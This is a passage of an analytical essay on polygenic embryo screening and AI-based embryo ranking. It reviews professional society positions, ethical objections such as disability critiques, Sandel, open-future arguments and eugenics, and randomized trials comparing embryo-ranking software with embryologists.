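These arguments all concern disease. ASRM declines to discuss selection for height, intelligence or eye colour, saying only that it is "not within the scope of reproductive medicine". That is a claim about what doctors should do, and it needs more support than the committees give it. Capalbo and colleagues also separate traits from disease, because the expected gains for traits are small and uncertain, there is no clear medical benefit, and the social questions are different. Clinicians seem to agree. The review describes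 an interview study of 27 American fertility specialists, in which 17 would offer or discuss polygenic screening for disease in at least some circumstances and none spoke favourably of screening for traits.

Body mass index (BMI) shows how hard it is to separate traits from diseases. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and doctors diagnose obesity at 30 or above. CBS News lists BMI with height and hair colour among the traits that Nucleus predicts. Capalbo and colleagues also class BMI as a trait, yet they describe a Genomic Prediction study that counted obesity among twenty diseases. A score for obesity and a score for BMI would put one couple's embryos in much the same order, because obesity is a high BMI. High blood pressure and high cholesterol are also the upper ranges of continuous measurements. The standard model for estimating the benefits of screening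 treats every disease this way, as an underlying quantity that varies smoothly from person to person and counts as illness above a threshold.

ASRM's distinction still holds in part. If none of a couple's embryos has much risk of obesity, a report on disease would show almost no difference between them, while a report on BMI would still rank the embryo predicted to be leanest first. Clinics could therefore respect the distinction by reporting risks of illness and leaving out predicted measurements. There is also a medical reason to do this. Capalbo and colleagues name obesity and schizophrenia as one of the few pairs of conditions in which a lower genetic risk of one goes with a higher risk of the other, so parents who chose the lowest predicted BMI might accept a slightly higher risk of schizophrenia for no gain in health. But a couple who want a slim child for the sake of looks could still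 choose by obesity risk, and the clinic would have no way to tell.

### Ishii's proposal

ASRM allows embryo testing for single-gene variants that raise the risk of disease in adulthood without making it certain, such as the BRCA variants. So it can't object to polygenic scores merely because they give probabilities or concern illness in later life. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, suggests that the same reasoning could justify polygenic screening for late-onset disease, but says governments should consider prohibiting it for now.

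Ishii's main worry is that the child may not turn out as predicted. A low score for type 2 diabetes will help only if the child also eats well and exercises, and parents who trust the score most may be the least likely to ensure this. If they do enforce a strict regime, the teenager may resent it and eventually refuse. The argument is plausible for some families, but it is a guess about behaviour, and parents who spend thousands of dollars on a child's health before birth might just as easily fuss over it afterwards. Ishii cites a survey in which Americans named false expectations as their most frequent concern, but a survey of opinion can't show that the concern is justified.

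Ishii thinks some countries might later cautiously permit screening for serious late-onset diseases that have no treatment, or only treatments that work poorly or are very burdensome. Parents would have to tell the child about the selection, and a child who agreed could also learn the score, with genetic counselling. These rules take the child's interests more seriously than anything the companies offer. The choice of diseases is odder, however, because predictions for late-onset diseases take the longest to check, and a disease with no treatment today may have one by the time the child is sixty. Type 1 diabetes would fall outside the exception, even though it often appears in childhood and researchers could therefore test a score for it much sooner.

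### Can anyone meet the burden of proof?

Supporters of screening reply that nobody can supply the evidence the societies ask for. They argue that if clinics must wait until today's embryos reach old age, no couple now alive will be able to use screening. ASRM accepts that nobody can assess long-term predictions until decades have passed. Grebe and colleagues go further and suggest that the difficulty of running a proper trial "may be a sufficient argument against the procedure altogether".

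That suggestion would also rule out screening embryos for BRCA variants. Capalbo and colleagues observe that many countries allow this screening although no such trial exists for it either. They also note that biologists know how BRCA variants cause cancer but mostly don't know how the variants in a polygenic score act. The difference in the size of the effect probably matters more. A BRCA variant raises the risk of cancer so much that selecting against it would very likely still help if diets and medicines changed, whereas the small advantage from a polygenic score could disappear. So it is reasonable to demand more evidence for polygenic scores than for BRCA screening, but not evidence that would come too late to be useful.

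Comparisons between adult siblings can provide some useful evidence, and Grebe and colleagues regard them as the strongest available short of a trial. Embryos from one couple are also siblings, so a score that predicts which brother or sister later falls ill should also be informative about embryos. These studies address clinical validity, but they can't show what happens to families who use the test.

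Grebe and colleagues estimate that a trial in type 1 diabetes would take about ten years. Its size would depend heavily on the participants' starting risk. ASRM quotes a projected fall of 0.12 percentage points from a starting risk of 0.34 per cent. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a difference that small would take roughly 30,000 children in each group, far more than the companies have ever screened. In families where the starting risk is around 5 per cent and selection halves it, about 900 in each group would be enough, or somewhat more if researchers followed the children for only ten years. Capalbo and colleagues also give priority to studying families with a history of severe disease. Even a clear success would leave some doubt. Type 1 diabetes is becoming more common worldwide, probably for environmental reasons, so a score that worked for children born in one decade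 might work less well for those born in the next.

The harms are much quicker to study than the benefits. Researchers could give a polygenic report to a random half of couples who are already having a biopsy, and within two or three years compare live births, repeat egg collections, unused embryos and anxiety between the two groups. Grebe and colleagues accept that prospective trials could evaluate many aspects of the practice. If the harms proved small, even a modest benefit supported by sibling studies might justify offering the report to couples already in treatment. None of the four societies has said what results would change its recommendation, so companies can fairly complain that they don't know what they have to prove.

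## The case against ranking embryos by their predicted traits

Good trials could eventually satisfy most of the professional societies, but some critics would still object. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) list the tests' errors at length and then say that screening would be wrong even if it were flawless. To judge such claims, it helps to imagine a company whose risk estimates are exactly right and whose test is perfectly safe.

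### What the ethics literature discusses

Academics pay less attention to objections of this sort than to doubts about the evidence. Cohn and colleagues searched PubMed, Web of Science and PhilPapers on 24 September 2024 for the terms "polygenic", "embryo" and "ethic". Including nine papers found through citations, they had 399 records. After removing 139 duplicates and screening out 206 other papers, they kept 54. One of them sorted the papers' contents under four standard principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice) and a fifth heading, social and cultural perceptions. A second checked the sorting, and the two agreed on 85 per cent of it.

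Of the 54 papers in the review, 44 discussed uncertainty about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, 41 discussed informed consent and counselling, and 29 discussed unequal access. Eugenics, psychological harm and pleiotropy (one DNA variant influencing several traits) each appeared in 24 papers, and stigma and discrimination appeared in 22. Only nine papers discussed how people view disability, three discussed the future child's autonomy, and one discussed feminism. The moral status of the embryo was not among the review's nineteen themes.

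These figures measure attention rather than agreement, since a paper can raise the charge of eugenics only to dismiss it. The search probably also missed many people who oppose IVF altogether, because they have little reason to write about polygenic scores.

### A message about disabled people

According to the expressivist objection, selecting against embryos with a disability sends a hurtful message about the people who live with it. Parens and Asch (1999), in *The Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing*, gave the objection its best-known statement, in a discussion of tests during pregnancy. Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, set it out in steps, roughly as follows:

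1. Selecting against a disability conveys disrespect for disabled people.
2. People have a moral reason not to convey such disrespect.
3. So people have a moral reason not to select against disability.

The first premise is ambiguous because "conveys" can mean different things. If it means that parents intend to insult disabled people, the premise is almost never true. Campbell and Stramondo point out that people making such a large decision are thinking about its effect on their own family, and that anyone who wants to insult disabled people has easier ways to do it. If it means that the choice reveals contempt the parents already feel, the premise is true of only some parents. Others may be worried about the cost of care or about who will look after the child when they die. Even when the choice does reveal contempt, the contempt seems worse than the fact that the choice reveals it.

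On a third reading, the disrespect comes from the social meaning of the act. A raised middle finger is rude whatever the person intends, and perhaps selection is disrespectful in the same way. Campbell and Stramondo find serious problems with this reading too. One obvious difference is that an embryo transfer has no agreed meaning and hardly anyone sees it.

They propose two narrower arguments. Under the first, people should avoid acts that others will perceive as ableist, meaning disrespectful of disabled people because of their disabilities, where that perception is likely to harm disabled people. Under the second, selection is wrong when ableist attitudes motivate it. Both are more plausible than the original argument, but neither shows that selection is wrong in general, since the first depends on consequences and the second on the parents' reasons. Specialists never agreed on the original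 argument either. Parens and Asch later edited a book on the subject, and the Catholic Health Association's *Book Review — Prenatal Testing and Disability Rights* notes that several of the book's contributors challenged the argument.

Polygenic ranking weakens the objection in one respect. An embryo with a high score for diabetes may well become a person without diabetes, so passing it over implies less about people with diabetes than rejecting an embryo certain to have the disease. Disability scholars also object that testing lets a single trait stand for a whole person. A ranking built from a dozen scores replaces that trait with a single number, which is little better.

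Campbell and Stramondo report that scholars often find the objection more forceful against laws and policies than against individual choices, and Kaposy (2021), in *An Expressivist Disability Critique of the Expansion of Prenatal Genomics*, defends a version that targets the growth of testing as a whole. The objection is therefore stronger against a company that decides how bad schizophrenia is and applies that weight to every customer's embryos, which is closer to making policy than to making a private choice. But health economists use similar weights to compare treatments, so anyone who finds the weights insulting should object to those comparisons too, as some disability advocates do.

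### Sandel on accepting a child as given

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) focuses on the parents' attitude. He thinks good parents accept a child whose qualities they did not choose, which he calls an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. In his view, parents who choose their child's traits act on a wish to master something they should leave alone, and they lose some humility and some sympathy for other people as a result, even if they never mistreat the child.

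To isolate this objection, Sandel describes a clinic that sorted sperm so that couples could choose a child's sex. The process destroyed no embryos, and to avoid creating a surplus of boys, the clinic accepted only couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of. He still finds the practice troubling, and thinks the only remaining explanation is the parents' desire for control.

Defenders of selection ask how it differs from piano lessons and private tutors. Sandel says it differs less than people suppose, and takes the similarity as a reason to criticise the tutoring. He agrees that parents should develop their children's talents, but thinks that ambitious parents now overdo it and that genetic selection is part of the same excess. His position is consistent, but it makes the objection much milder than it first appears, because most people think a pushy parent is making a mistake,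 not committing a serious wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), the philosopher Ronald Green replies that parents nearly always love the child they have, whatever its traits. But Sandel did not claim that selected children would go unloved. A better reply is that a couple choosing among four embryos control very little. Each embryo has a random mix of their genes, and choosing the one with the lowest risk of heart disease leaves almost everything about the child to chance. Sandel can answer that the desire for control matters even when it achieves little. However, he also says that this desire would "disfigure" the relation between parent and child, which is a prediction about families, and he gives no evidence for it. Waters and colleagues cite as evidence a *Wired* article in which a psychologist describes young people who feel like "projects"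 because their parents selected donors or embryos. But psychologists mostly see families who are already in difficulty, and the article had no comparison group.

Sandel is more convincing about responsibility. Nobody can blame parents for a child's height while height is a matter of luck, but once they can choose it, they can be blamed for choosing badly or for not choosing. Fechtel describes the posters that Nucleus put up in the New York subway in the autumn of 2025, with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". He thinks the predictions may well improve, but he worries that the posters will still give prospective parents who read them one more thing to feel guilty about.

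Some patients would rather not choose an embryo themselves. Cohn and colleagues describe a study of Belgian patients who had already used embryo testing for single-gene disease or rearranged chromosomes. The patients largely agreed that if polygenic scores were involved, professionals should choose the embryo, to spare parents a difficult decision. This supports Sandel's point about the burden of choosing, but it doesn't fit his picture of parents driven by a wish for mastery.

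### The child's open future

In 1980 the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults must hold certain rights in trust for a child until the child is old enough to use them. In his example, a two-month-old baby can't walk yet, but cutting off its legs would violate, in advance, its right to walk down the street later. Critics of genetic selection extend this idea, arguing that a child has a right to reach adulthood with important options still open, and that parents can violate this right in advance when they close some of those options by selecting traits to suit a particular life. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* observes that people disagree a good deal about how selection is supposed to threaten the right.

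Sandel rejects the argument because no child chooses her own genes. If her parents don't choose them, they result from chance, which doesn't protect her options either.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum goes further and denies that Feinberg established the right at all. He argues that the amputation example is misleading because the baby already has a right not to be mutilated, and because losing the ability to walk is quite different from losing some of the places one might walk to. He adds that respecting autonomy means respecting what a person decides now. If Amitabh agrees to lend his pen today, it makes no difference that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child does not yet make autonomous decisions, so there are none to respect.

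That last step does not follow, because a trustee who misspends a child's inheritance wrongs her even if she could not have spent it herself for another fifteen years. Millum's further point is harder to answer. If the right protects every option, no parent can respect it, because any upbringing closes off some options. If it protects only a reasonable range, some other principle has to determine which options count, and the argument then rests on that principle rather than on the right.

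The moderate version would allow most of what the companies sell. A lower risk of heart disease takes no options away from a child, and a higher IQ probably adds more than it removes. The right matters most when parents choose a trait that limits the child's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two Deaf women who sought a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child. The philosophers Dena Davis and Nicholas Agar both object to deliberately making such a choice because it reduces the child's options. The expressivist objection does not apply to these women, since they were selecting for a disability, not against one.

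Screening could also compromise the child's autonomy by revealing genetic risks that she may not want anyone to know, a concern raised in the three papers that Cohn and colleagues list on this theme. For example, parents may learn an embryo's risk of Alzheimer's disease when their daughter, at thirty, might have preferred that nobody found out. More accurate predictions make this problem worse. A company could avoid much of it by giving parents only the ranking and deleting the scores, but the parents could not then check how it had weighed one disease against another.

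### The moral status of the embryo

Waters and colleagues argue that an embryo is already a living member of the human species, because every adult was once an embryo and an embryo directs its own growth from conception. They conclude that it deserves respect whatever its genetic prospects. On this view, ranking embryos is wrong however accurate the ranking, because it gives some the chance to develop and leaves others frozen or discarded. They quote Ari Schulman, an editor at *The New Atlantis*, who contrasts cancer screening, which helps the patient live, with embryo screening, which prevents the disease by killing the patient.

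The disagreement is about what follows from the biology, which few people dispute. An adult is also the same organism as the newborn she once was, yet she has rights that the newborn lacks, so continuity alone can't show that an embryo has all the rights of a person. Opponents of embryo destruction reply that a right to life, unlike a right to vote, does not depend on what someone is able to do. Their critics deny this, and no fact about embryos seems likely to settle the question.

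The objection to discarding embryos, if sound, applies to far more than ranking. IVF often produces more embryos than a couple will use, and a couple who chose by lot would leave just as many unused. Sandel makes the same point about sex selection, arguing that an objection to discarding embryos is not an objection to choosing a child's sex. It is also the only objection here that applies to image-based ranking, which predicts no traits of the child. Waters and colleagues do object to image software, on the grounds that it takes over judgments that belong to human conscience.

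Ranking can still add to the loss of embryos. Waters and colleagues think it gives people a strong incentive to create more of them than they otherwise would, though a couple who eventually transfer every embryo on the list discard none.

*The Economist* endorsed embryo screening in an article praising "designer-ish babies", arguing that parents simply want to give their children the best chance. In *Against Designer-ish Babies*, Pelliccioni (2026) replied for Rehumanize International, which opposes embryo destruction, abortion, war and capital punishment.

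### Whether this is eugenics

Modern eugenics began in nineteenth-century Britain with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve "human stock" by managing who had children with whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how governments and enthusiasts applied the idea. American county fairs gave prizes to "fitter families", much as they did to livestock. American states sterilised people whom officials labelled feeble-minded, and did not officially stop until the late 1970s. Nazi Germany banned marriages, forcibly sterilised people, killed patients in institutions and murdered millions in death camps, all in the name of the nation's health.

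Some philosophers, including Agar, defend what they call liberal eugenics, in which parents make genetic choices according to their own values and the state stays neutral. Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a "genetic supermarket" of this kind. He thought its great merit was that nobody would decide centrally what future people should be like.

| | State eugenics | Liberal eugenics |
|---|---|---|
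| Aim | Better offspring | Better offspring |
| View of inherited traits | Some are better than others | Some are better than others |
| Who chooses | Officials, courts and institutions | Parents |
| Main methods | Sterilisation, marriage bans and, in Nazi Germany, killing | Selecting donors or embryos; in future, perhaps, editing genes |
| Intended beneficiary | The nation | The child or the family |
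| Idea of a good life | One official ideal | The parents' own, within limits |
| Science | Largely wrong, with poverty treated as hereditary | Much better, though still uncertain |

The first two rows make the word "eugenics" literally accurate, but the others show why it misleads. The worst things state eugenicists did were to sterilise and kill people who already existed. People who pay Nucleus for a ranking do neither, so critics who call it eugenics need a reason to think that something in the first two rows was wrong in itself.

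Sandel compares two American sperm banks. Robert Graham founded the first to improve humanity with the sperm of Nobel laureates. The second, California Cryobank, wanted only to please its customers, who preferred tall graduates. A co-founder said that it would supply high-school dropouts if customers asked for them. Sandel argues that anyone who finds the first bank sinister should feel the same about the second, since both treat children as products of design. But one can dislike Graham's bank for its contempt towards ordinary people, and a customer who wants a tall donor need not share that contempt.

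The two kinds of eugenics are harder to separate than they look in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savulescu, who opposes legal coercion, thinks governments might have good reason to encourage selection with campaigns like those against smoking. A government that did so would no longer be neutral. Nozick's supermarket also depends on a wide variety of choices. If most parents accept the default score from one of three or four companies, the few people who set those scores will have made something close to a central decision.

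The American public seems both uneasy about embryo screening and interested in it. In a survey that Cohn and colleagues cite, over 90 per cent of respondents were concerned that screening would promote eugenic thinking, and about a third would consider IVF specifically to have their embryos screened, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

### Where the objectors disagree

In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) applies the term "eugenics" to Nucleus, but he does not object to the National Health Service screening embryos for serious single-gene diseases. He objects to unproven predictions, the selection of non-medical traits, and advertising that makes parents who decline seem negligent. He also cites the argument, from a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that leaving polygenic screening to the market is itself a policy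 choice because it allows companies to shape reproduction. Much of this criticism would no longer apply if a public health service offered accurate disease scores without advertising them.

The disability critics' objection is strongest against the tests that Ball finds easiest to accept, those for single-gene disease and Down's syndrome, because the rejected embryo would have had the condition. It barely applies to selection for height. Sandel objects most to selection for height and intelligence, and he regards curing or preventing illness as a way of honouring nature. It is doubtful that embryo selection counts as preventing illness, since it makes no embryo healthier, but Sandel plainly has more sympathy for parents who fear a disease than for those who want an athlete.

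Most scholars who developed the disability critique support abortion rights and do not want the law to restrict a woman's choice. Waters and colleagues use the same critique but regret that disability rights have become tied to support for abortion.

Waters and colleagues ask Congress for measures that are much closer to Ball's position than to their own argument. The measures would forbid destroying embryos over eye colour, height, intelligence or personality, ban the marketing of trait scores, and require federal review of new AI ranking software before it goes on sale. Disease screening would remain legal, with stricter rules on consent and privacy. A clinic could still discard an embryo because it would have cystic fibrosis. Disability critics object most to this kind of choice, and it is impermissible under the argument from moral status.

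## Whether image-reading AI picks embryos better than embryologists

Most objections to choosing a child's traits don't apply to image-based ranking, but couples still need to know whether they are more likely to have a baby when the software chooses the embryo than when an embryologist does. Researchers have begun to test this.

### Contests on old photographs

Most studies use embryos whose outcomes clinics already know. *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists*, a systematic review from 2023, found that AI models were generally more accurate than embryologists, though their performance varied widely. Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*. They assembled 1,681 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one transferred embryo that had succeeded and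 one that had failed, and had twenty embryologists and a program called EMBRYOAID pick the successful one. The program was right 70.1 per cent of the time and the average embryologist 67.7 per cent. A majority vote of the twenty embryologists was right 69.5 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the program's result. The embryologists had between two and thirty-seven years of experience, and those with more experience did no better.

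A clinic has to choose among one woman's embryos. Wygocki and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the company MIM Fertility, matched embryos by clinic and not by mother, so the program may have gained from differences between women. They could also use only embryos that an embryologist had already judged good enough to transfer, because the outcomes of the others are unknown. Kragh and Karstoft (2021) warned in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* that many claims of AI's superiority rest on retrospective data like this and don't mention the possible bias.

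A worse problem is that some older accuracy figures treat untransferred embryos as failures. ASRM's committee opinion *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) credits a model called IVY with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. But Wygocki and colleagues explain that a model with this score had counted untransferred embryos as failures, and that these made up about 90 per cent of the data. Once other researchers corrected for this, its accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The developers of iDAScore, Vitrolife's time-lapse program, report a more believable AUC of 0.67 for its first version in *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*.

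### The iDAScore trial

Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning women to have their embryo chosen by an embryologist or by AI. Between January 2020 and September 2022 they enrolled 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each woman had at least two embryos that had begun to form blastocysts by day five, and none planned to have them genetically tested. An embryologist picked the best embryo by eye, following a written order of priority, and recorded the choice before a computer assigned the woman to a group. The clinic transferred the embryologist's choice in the control group; in the other group, it ran iDAScore and transferred the embryo with the highest score. Neither the woman nor her doctor knew which method the clinic had used until after the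 transfer.

In the AI group, 248 of 533 women (46.5 per cent) had a pregnancy with a heartbeat, compared with 257 of 533 (48.2 per cent) in the control group. The difference was −1.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −7.7 to 4.3, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data). The live birth rate was 39.8 per cent in the AI group and 43.5 per cent in the control group, a difference that chance could also explain.

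Illingworth and colleagues set out to show only that the software was not much worse than an embryologist (non-inferiority). They decided in advance that a loss of five percentage points would be too much, so the whole confidence interval had to lie above −5. The interval instead ran from nearly eight fewer pregnancies per hundred women to four more, so the trial showed neither that iDAScore is as good as an embryologist nor that it is worse.

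Three accounts of the trial are more favourable to the software because they treat a failure to detect harm as evidence that there was none. Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, correctly reports that the trial did not demonstrate non-inferiority, but then adds that the AI arm "was not inferior either". ASRM writes that the trial "showed no harm", and Medical Xpress wrote in the headline of *Can AI pick IVF embryos as well as a human?* (2024) that it "shows promise".

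Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the control group's pregnancy rate, which was 48.2 per cent rather than the 35.4 per cent they expected. The higher rate widened the interval only slightly. At the expected rate, it would still have reached down to about −7.4. The larger problem was that they sized the trial by assuming iDAScore would raise the pregnancy rate by five points. If the two methods were equally good, the trial would have needed nearly four times as many women to have the usual 90 per cent chance of success. Vitrolife funded the trial and its employees helped design it and write it up, but independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

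Among women who had a fresh transfer, iDAScore did slightly better than embryologists, with 48.1 per cent pregnant against 44.5. Among those whose clinics froze every embryo first, it did much worse, with 49.5 per cent against 61.3. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that iDAScore may favour embryos that tolerate freezing poorly, but they also say that chance could account for the difference. The result deserves a follow-up because a real difference could matter a good deal to couples who have their embryos' DNA tested, since they have to freeze all of them.

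### A second trial and a different pass mark

Researchers had already tested the older scoring formulas based on time-lapse films, with little success. *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports live birth rates of 33.7 per cent with a time-lapse score and 36.6 and 33.0 per cent with two kinds of ordinary assessment. The rates did not differ significantly.

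A second large trial of AI selection, called LOTUS, tested Embryo Predict, a program from the American company Alife Health that scores each embryo from a single photograph. The American regulator, FDA (2026), summarised the results when it cleared the program for sale in May 2026. Seven American clinics enrolled 444 women between 2022 and 2024. The main analysis covered the 283 who had a transfer and at least two suitable embryos. In this trial the embryologist saw the score and could overrule it.

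| | iDAScore trial | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 1,066 | 283 |
| Pregnant, AI group | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Pregnant, control group | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | 4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) |
| Largest acceptable loss, set by the researchers | 5 points | 10 points |
| Non-inferior by that standard | No | Yes |

Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, calls these results divergent because LOTUS met its endpoint and the iDAScore trial did not. But the trials used different margins to define success. The iDAScore trial would have passed with a ten-point margin, and LOTUS would have failed with a five-point margin. Their intervals overlap heavily, and a rough pooling of the trials gives a difference of almost exactly zero, give or take about five points. Pooling two different products is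 crude, and we can learn little about either one from it, but the result gives no reason to think that one program works and the other doesn't.

A ten-point margin is also very generous, since few couples would call two methods equivalent if one might result in ten fewer pregnancies per hundred transfers. FDA states that the data do not support a claim of improved pregnancy outcomes. It cleared Embryo Predict because the program was as safe and effective as an older device, Eeva, which does not predict pregnancy either. Alife now sells the program in the United States, Europe and Britain, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment Tool*.

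Neither trial shows that AI selection raises the chance of pregnancy, and neither rules out a modest gain or loss. Its one clear advantage is that it saves time, about three minutes per patient in the iDAScore trial. That helps a busy laboratory, and AI may also make grading more consistent because fatigue doesn't affect it. Still, patients should not expect to pay extra for AI selection.

### Why the order can't change the total

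Even a perfect ranking could do less than patients might hope. Suppose a couple have three frozen embryos with a 60, 40 and 20 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and they will transfer one at a time until they have a baby or run out. They end up with nothing only if all three fail:

$$P(\text{at least one birth}) = 1 - (1-0.6)(1-0.4)(1-0.2) = 0.808$$

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the couple's chance is about 81 per cent whichever embryo is transferred first. But the order affects how long they wait. They will need 1.64 transfers on average if they start with the best embryo, 2.28 if they start with the worst, and about 1.95 in a random order. A perfect ranking saves this couple roughly a third of a transfer compared with a random order, and embryologists already achieve part of that saving by eye. Dirican concludes that AI could show an advantage only in the time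 to pregnancy, the miscarriage rate per transfer and the number of transfers per birth.

Avoiding failed transfers is still worthwhile, since each one costs money and often causes weeks of grief. The argument also assumes that couples keep trying after a failed transfer. A couple who can face only one transfer have a 60 per cent chance with the best embryo and 20 per cent with the worst, so their chance depends heavily on which embryo is transferred first.

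Software can also affect a couple's total chance of a birth if clinics use it to decide which embryos to keep. In the iDAScore trial, clinics froze every embryo that met their normal standard, and in the AI group they also froze some others that scored at least five. The AI group averaged 4.8 frozen embryos per woman, against 4.1 in the control group, and the extra freezing rule may partly explain the gap. Nobody has reported whether the additional embryos led to births. Discarding embryos because of low scores could lower the couple's total chance.

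### A different embryo, and features nobody chose

Illingworth and colleagues could compare iDAScore's choice of embryo with the embryologist's for 523 women in the AI group. The choices matched for 344 of them, or 65.8 per cent. Progress Educational Trust's *AI system for embryo selection tested on IVF patients* puts the match rate at 68.5 per cent, but in the trial paper that figure is the share of control-group embryos with top grades.

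The other 179 women received an embryo that the embryologist would not have put first, and about 80 of them became pregnant. Those who wanted only one child and carried the pregnancy to term had a different child from the one they would probably have had otherwise. Software can therefore change who is born without changing how many babies are born, so it matters which features it favours.

Training rewards any pattern that correlates with pregnancy, including patterns nobody would have approved. On ASRM's podcast *Fertility and Sterility On Air* (2026), the editors of the society's journal recall a program that learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. An embryo model could similarly rely on the magnification of a particular clinic's microscope. That error would make the model unreliable in a new clinic, but it would distort the ranking of one couple's embryos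 less, because they all go under the same microscope. Misleading features that differ between sibling embryos are more worrying.

Ranking embryos with AI could lead a clinic to favour boys without anyone intending it. Some evidence suggests that male embryos develop slightly faster in the dish, and the developers of iDAScore report that it gives higher scores to faster-growing blastocysts, though they never trained it on growth rate. Illingworth and colleagues mention an earlier study of iDAScore in which the proportion of boys rose with the score, but the increase was not statistically significant.

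In their own trial, 53.5 per cent of the babies in the AI group were boys, compared with 58.6 per cent in the control group. The difference was not significant, but with around 440 births the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 13 percentage points. The control group's figure is more surprising, because about 51 per cent of babies in the general population are boys. Chance could produce such an excess but usually wouldn't. Embryologists also favour fast-growing embryos, so any bias towards boys in the software may come from a practice that clinics have followed for decades. Developers could test for this bias by comparing scores with the known sex of embryos that have had a chromosome count.

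### Whether a retrained copy would agree

A network starts training with random weights, so two copies trained on the same films will end up somewhat different. If both have learned what makes an embryo viable, they should still rank a couple's embryos in much the same order.

In a study discussed on the ASRM podcast, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital trained 50 copies of a model that reads single photographs, changing only the random starting point. Each copy ranked the embryos of 92 patients from their own hospital and 49 from Cornell. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The copies had similar overall accuracy, so the usual test of a model would not have revealed this disagreement. In about 15 to 17 per cent of cases, a copy ranked a poorly developed embryo above a good blastocyst,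 and some of those poor embryos had stopped growing.

Low agreement isn't necessarily alarming. If four embryos have nearly equal prospects, two sound models may well rank them differently, and the choice between them matters little. Embryologists also disagree. Dirican describes a study in which ten embryologists each chose one embryo in each of 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of the cases. But near-ties can't explain why a model would choose an embryo that had stopped growing.

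These were research models, and commercial products have some protection against such mistakes. Embryo Predict averages the outputs of six networks, which should cancel some of the randomness, and it scores only embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable. An installed program also gives the same film the same score each time. A new version could still change the ranking, so couples with frozen embryos might reasonably ask whether their ranking has changed. Vitrolife tested its first version in the trial and now sells a second.

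### Deferring to a score without reasons

In the iDAScore trial the software's choice was final, whereas in LOTUS the embryologist could overrule it and did so for 25 of 133 women. Of those 25, 19 (76 per cent) became pregnant, compared with 72 per cent of the women who received the top-scoring embryo. The numbers are far too small to show that the embryologists were right to overrule the software, but there is no sign that doing so caused harm.

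Whether an embryologist should defer to the program depends partly on how good she is, because deferring improves her choices only if the program is right more often than she is when they disagree. Alife also had five embryologists choose from 1,257 simulated batches of embryos with known outcomes. FDA reports that when one of them disagreed with the program, its choice led to pregnancy 60.4 per cent of the time and hers 52.0 per cent. When another disagreed, the embryologist's choice did better, at 59.6 per cent against 56.7. FDA cautions against inferring statistical significance from these comparisons, and the batches reused the same 438 embryos many times. Still, the results illustrate why telling every embryologist to trust the score could help one and make another worse.

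She can't easily tell which cases those are, because the program gives a score without reasons. Critics call such models black boxes and argue that clinics should use only models whose reasoning a person can follow. An embryologist who knew that a score depended on an odd shadow could ignore the score. Developers can produce heat maps showing which parts of an image most affected the score, but Illingworth and colleagues say that the clinical value of these maps needs further study. They take more comfort from iDAScore's strong correlation with the features embryologists already use. This correlation is reassuring about safety, but it also helps to explain why the software doesn't do better, because the more closely its scores follow an embryologist's grades, the less they can add.

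Companies reply that patients care about having a baby, not about how the program chose the embryo. When doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, they rely on trials showing that the drugs help, and no trial has yet shown that embryo software does.

Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign. Alife's label describes the score as extra information for an embryologist, which leaves the decision, and presumably the blame, with her and her clinic. That seems fair if she transfers an embryo that had visibly stopped growing, but less so if she relies on a score she can't check to choose between two embryos that look equally good. Good embryos often fail for unknown reasons, so a single failed transfer can't show that the ranking was wrong. Kurt Barnhart, the journal's editor-in-chief, says on the podcast that there is "almost no way for AI to fail", and suggests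 that clinics may be buying a "very, very expensive placebo".

A systematic error would show up only across hundreds of transfers. Manufacturers can collect results from many clinics, so they are better placed than any embryologist to find such errors and should be responsible for them. Clinics would still be responsible for reporting their outcomes and for noticing when their own pregnancy rate falls after an update.

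### The trial that would settle it

Illingworth and colleagues estimate that repeating their trial would require about 7,800 women to show non-inferiority if the true difference were −1.7 points, which they consider impractical. The two methods agreed for about two-thirds of the women, who would have received the same embryo in either group and so provided no information about which method was better. Any effect must have come from the remaining third, so an overall difference of −1.7 points corresponds to about −5 points among them. A different design would include fewer women for whom the methods agree.

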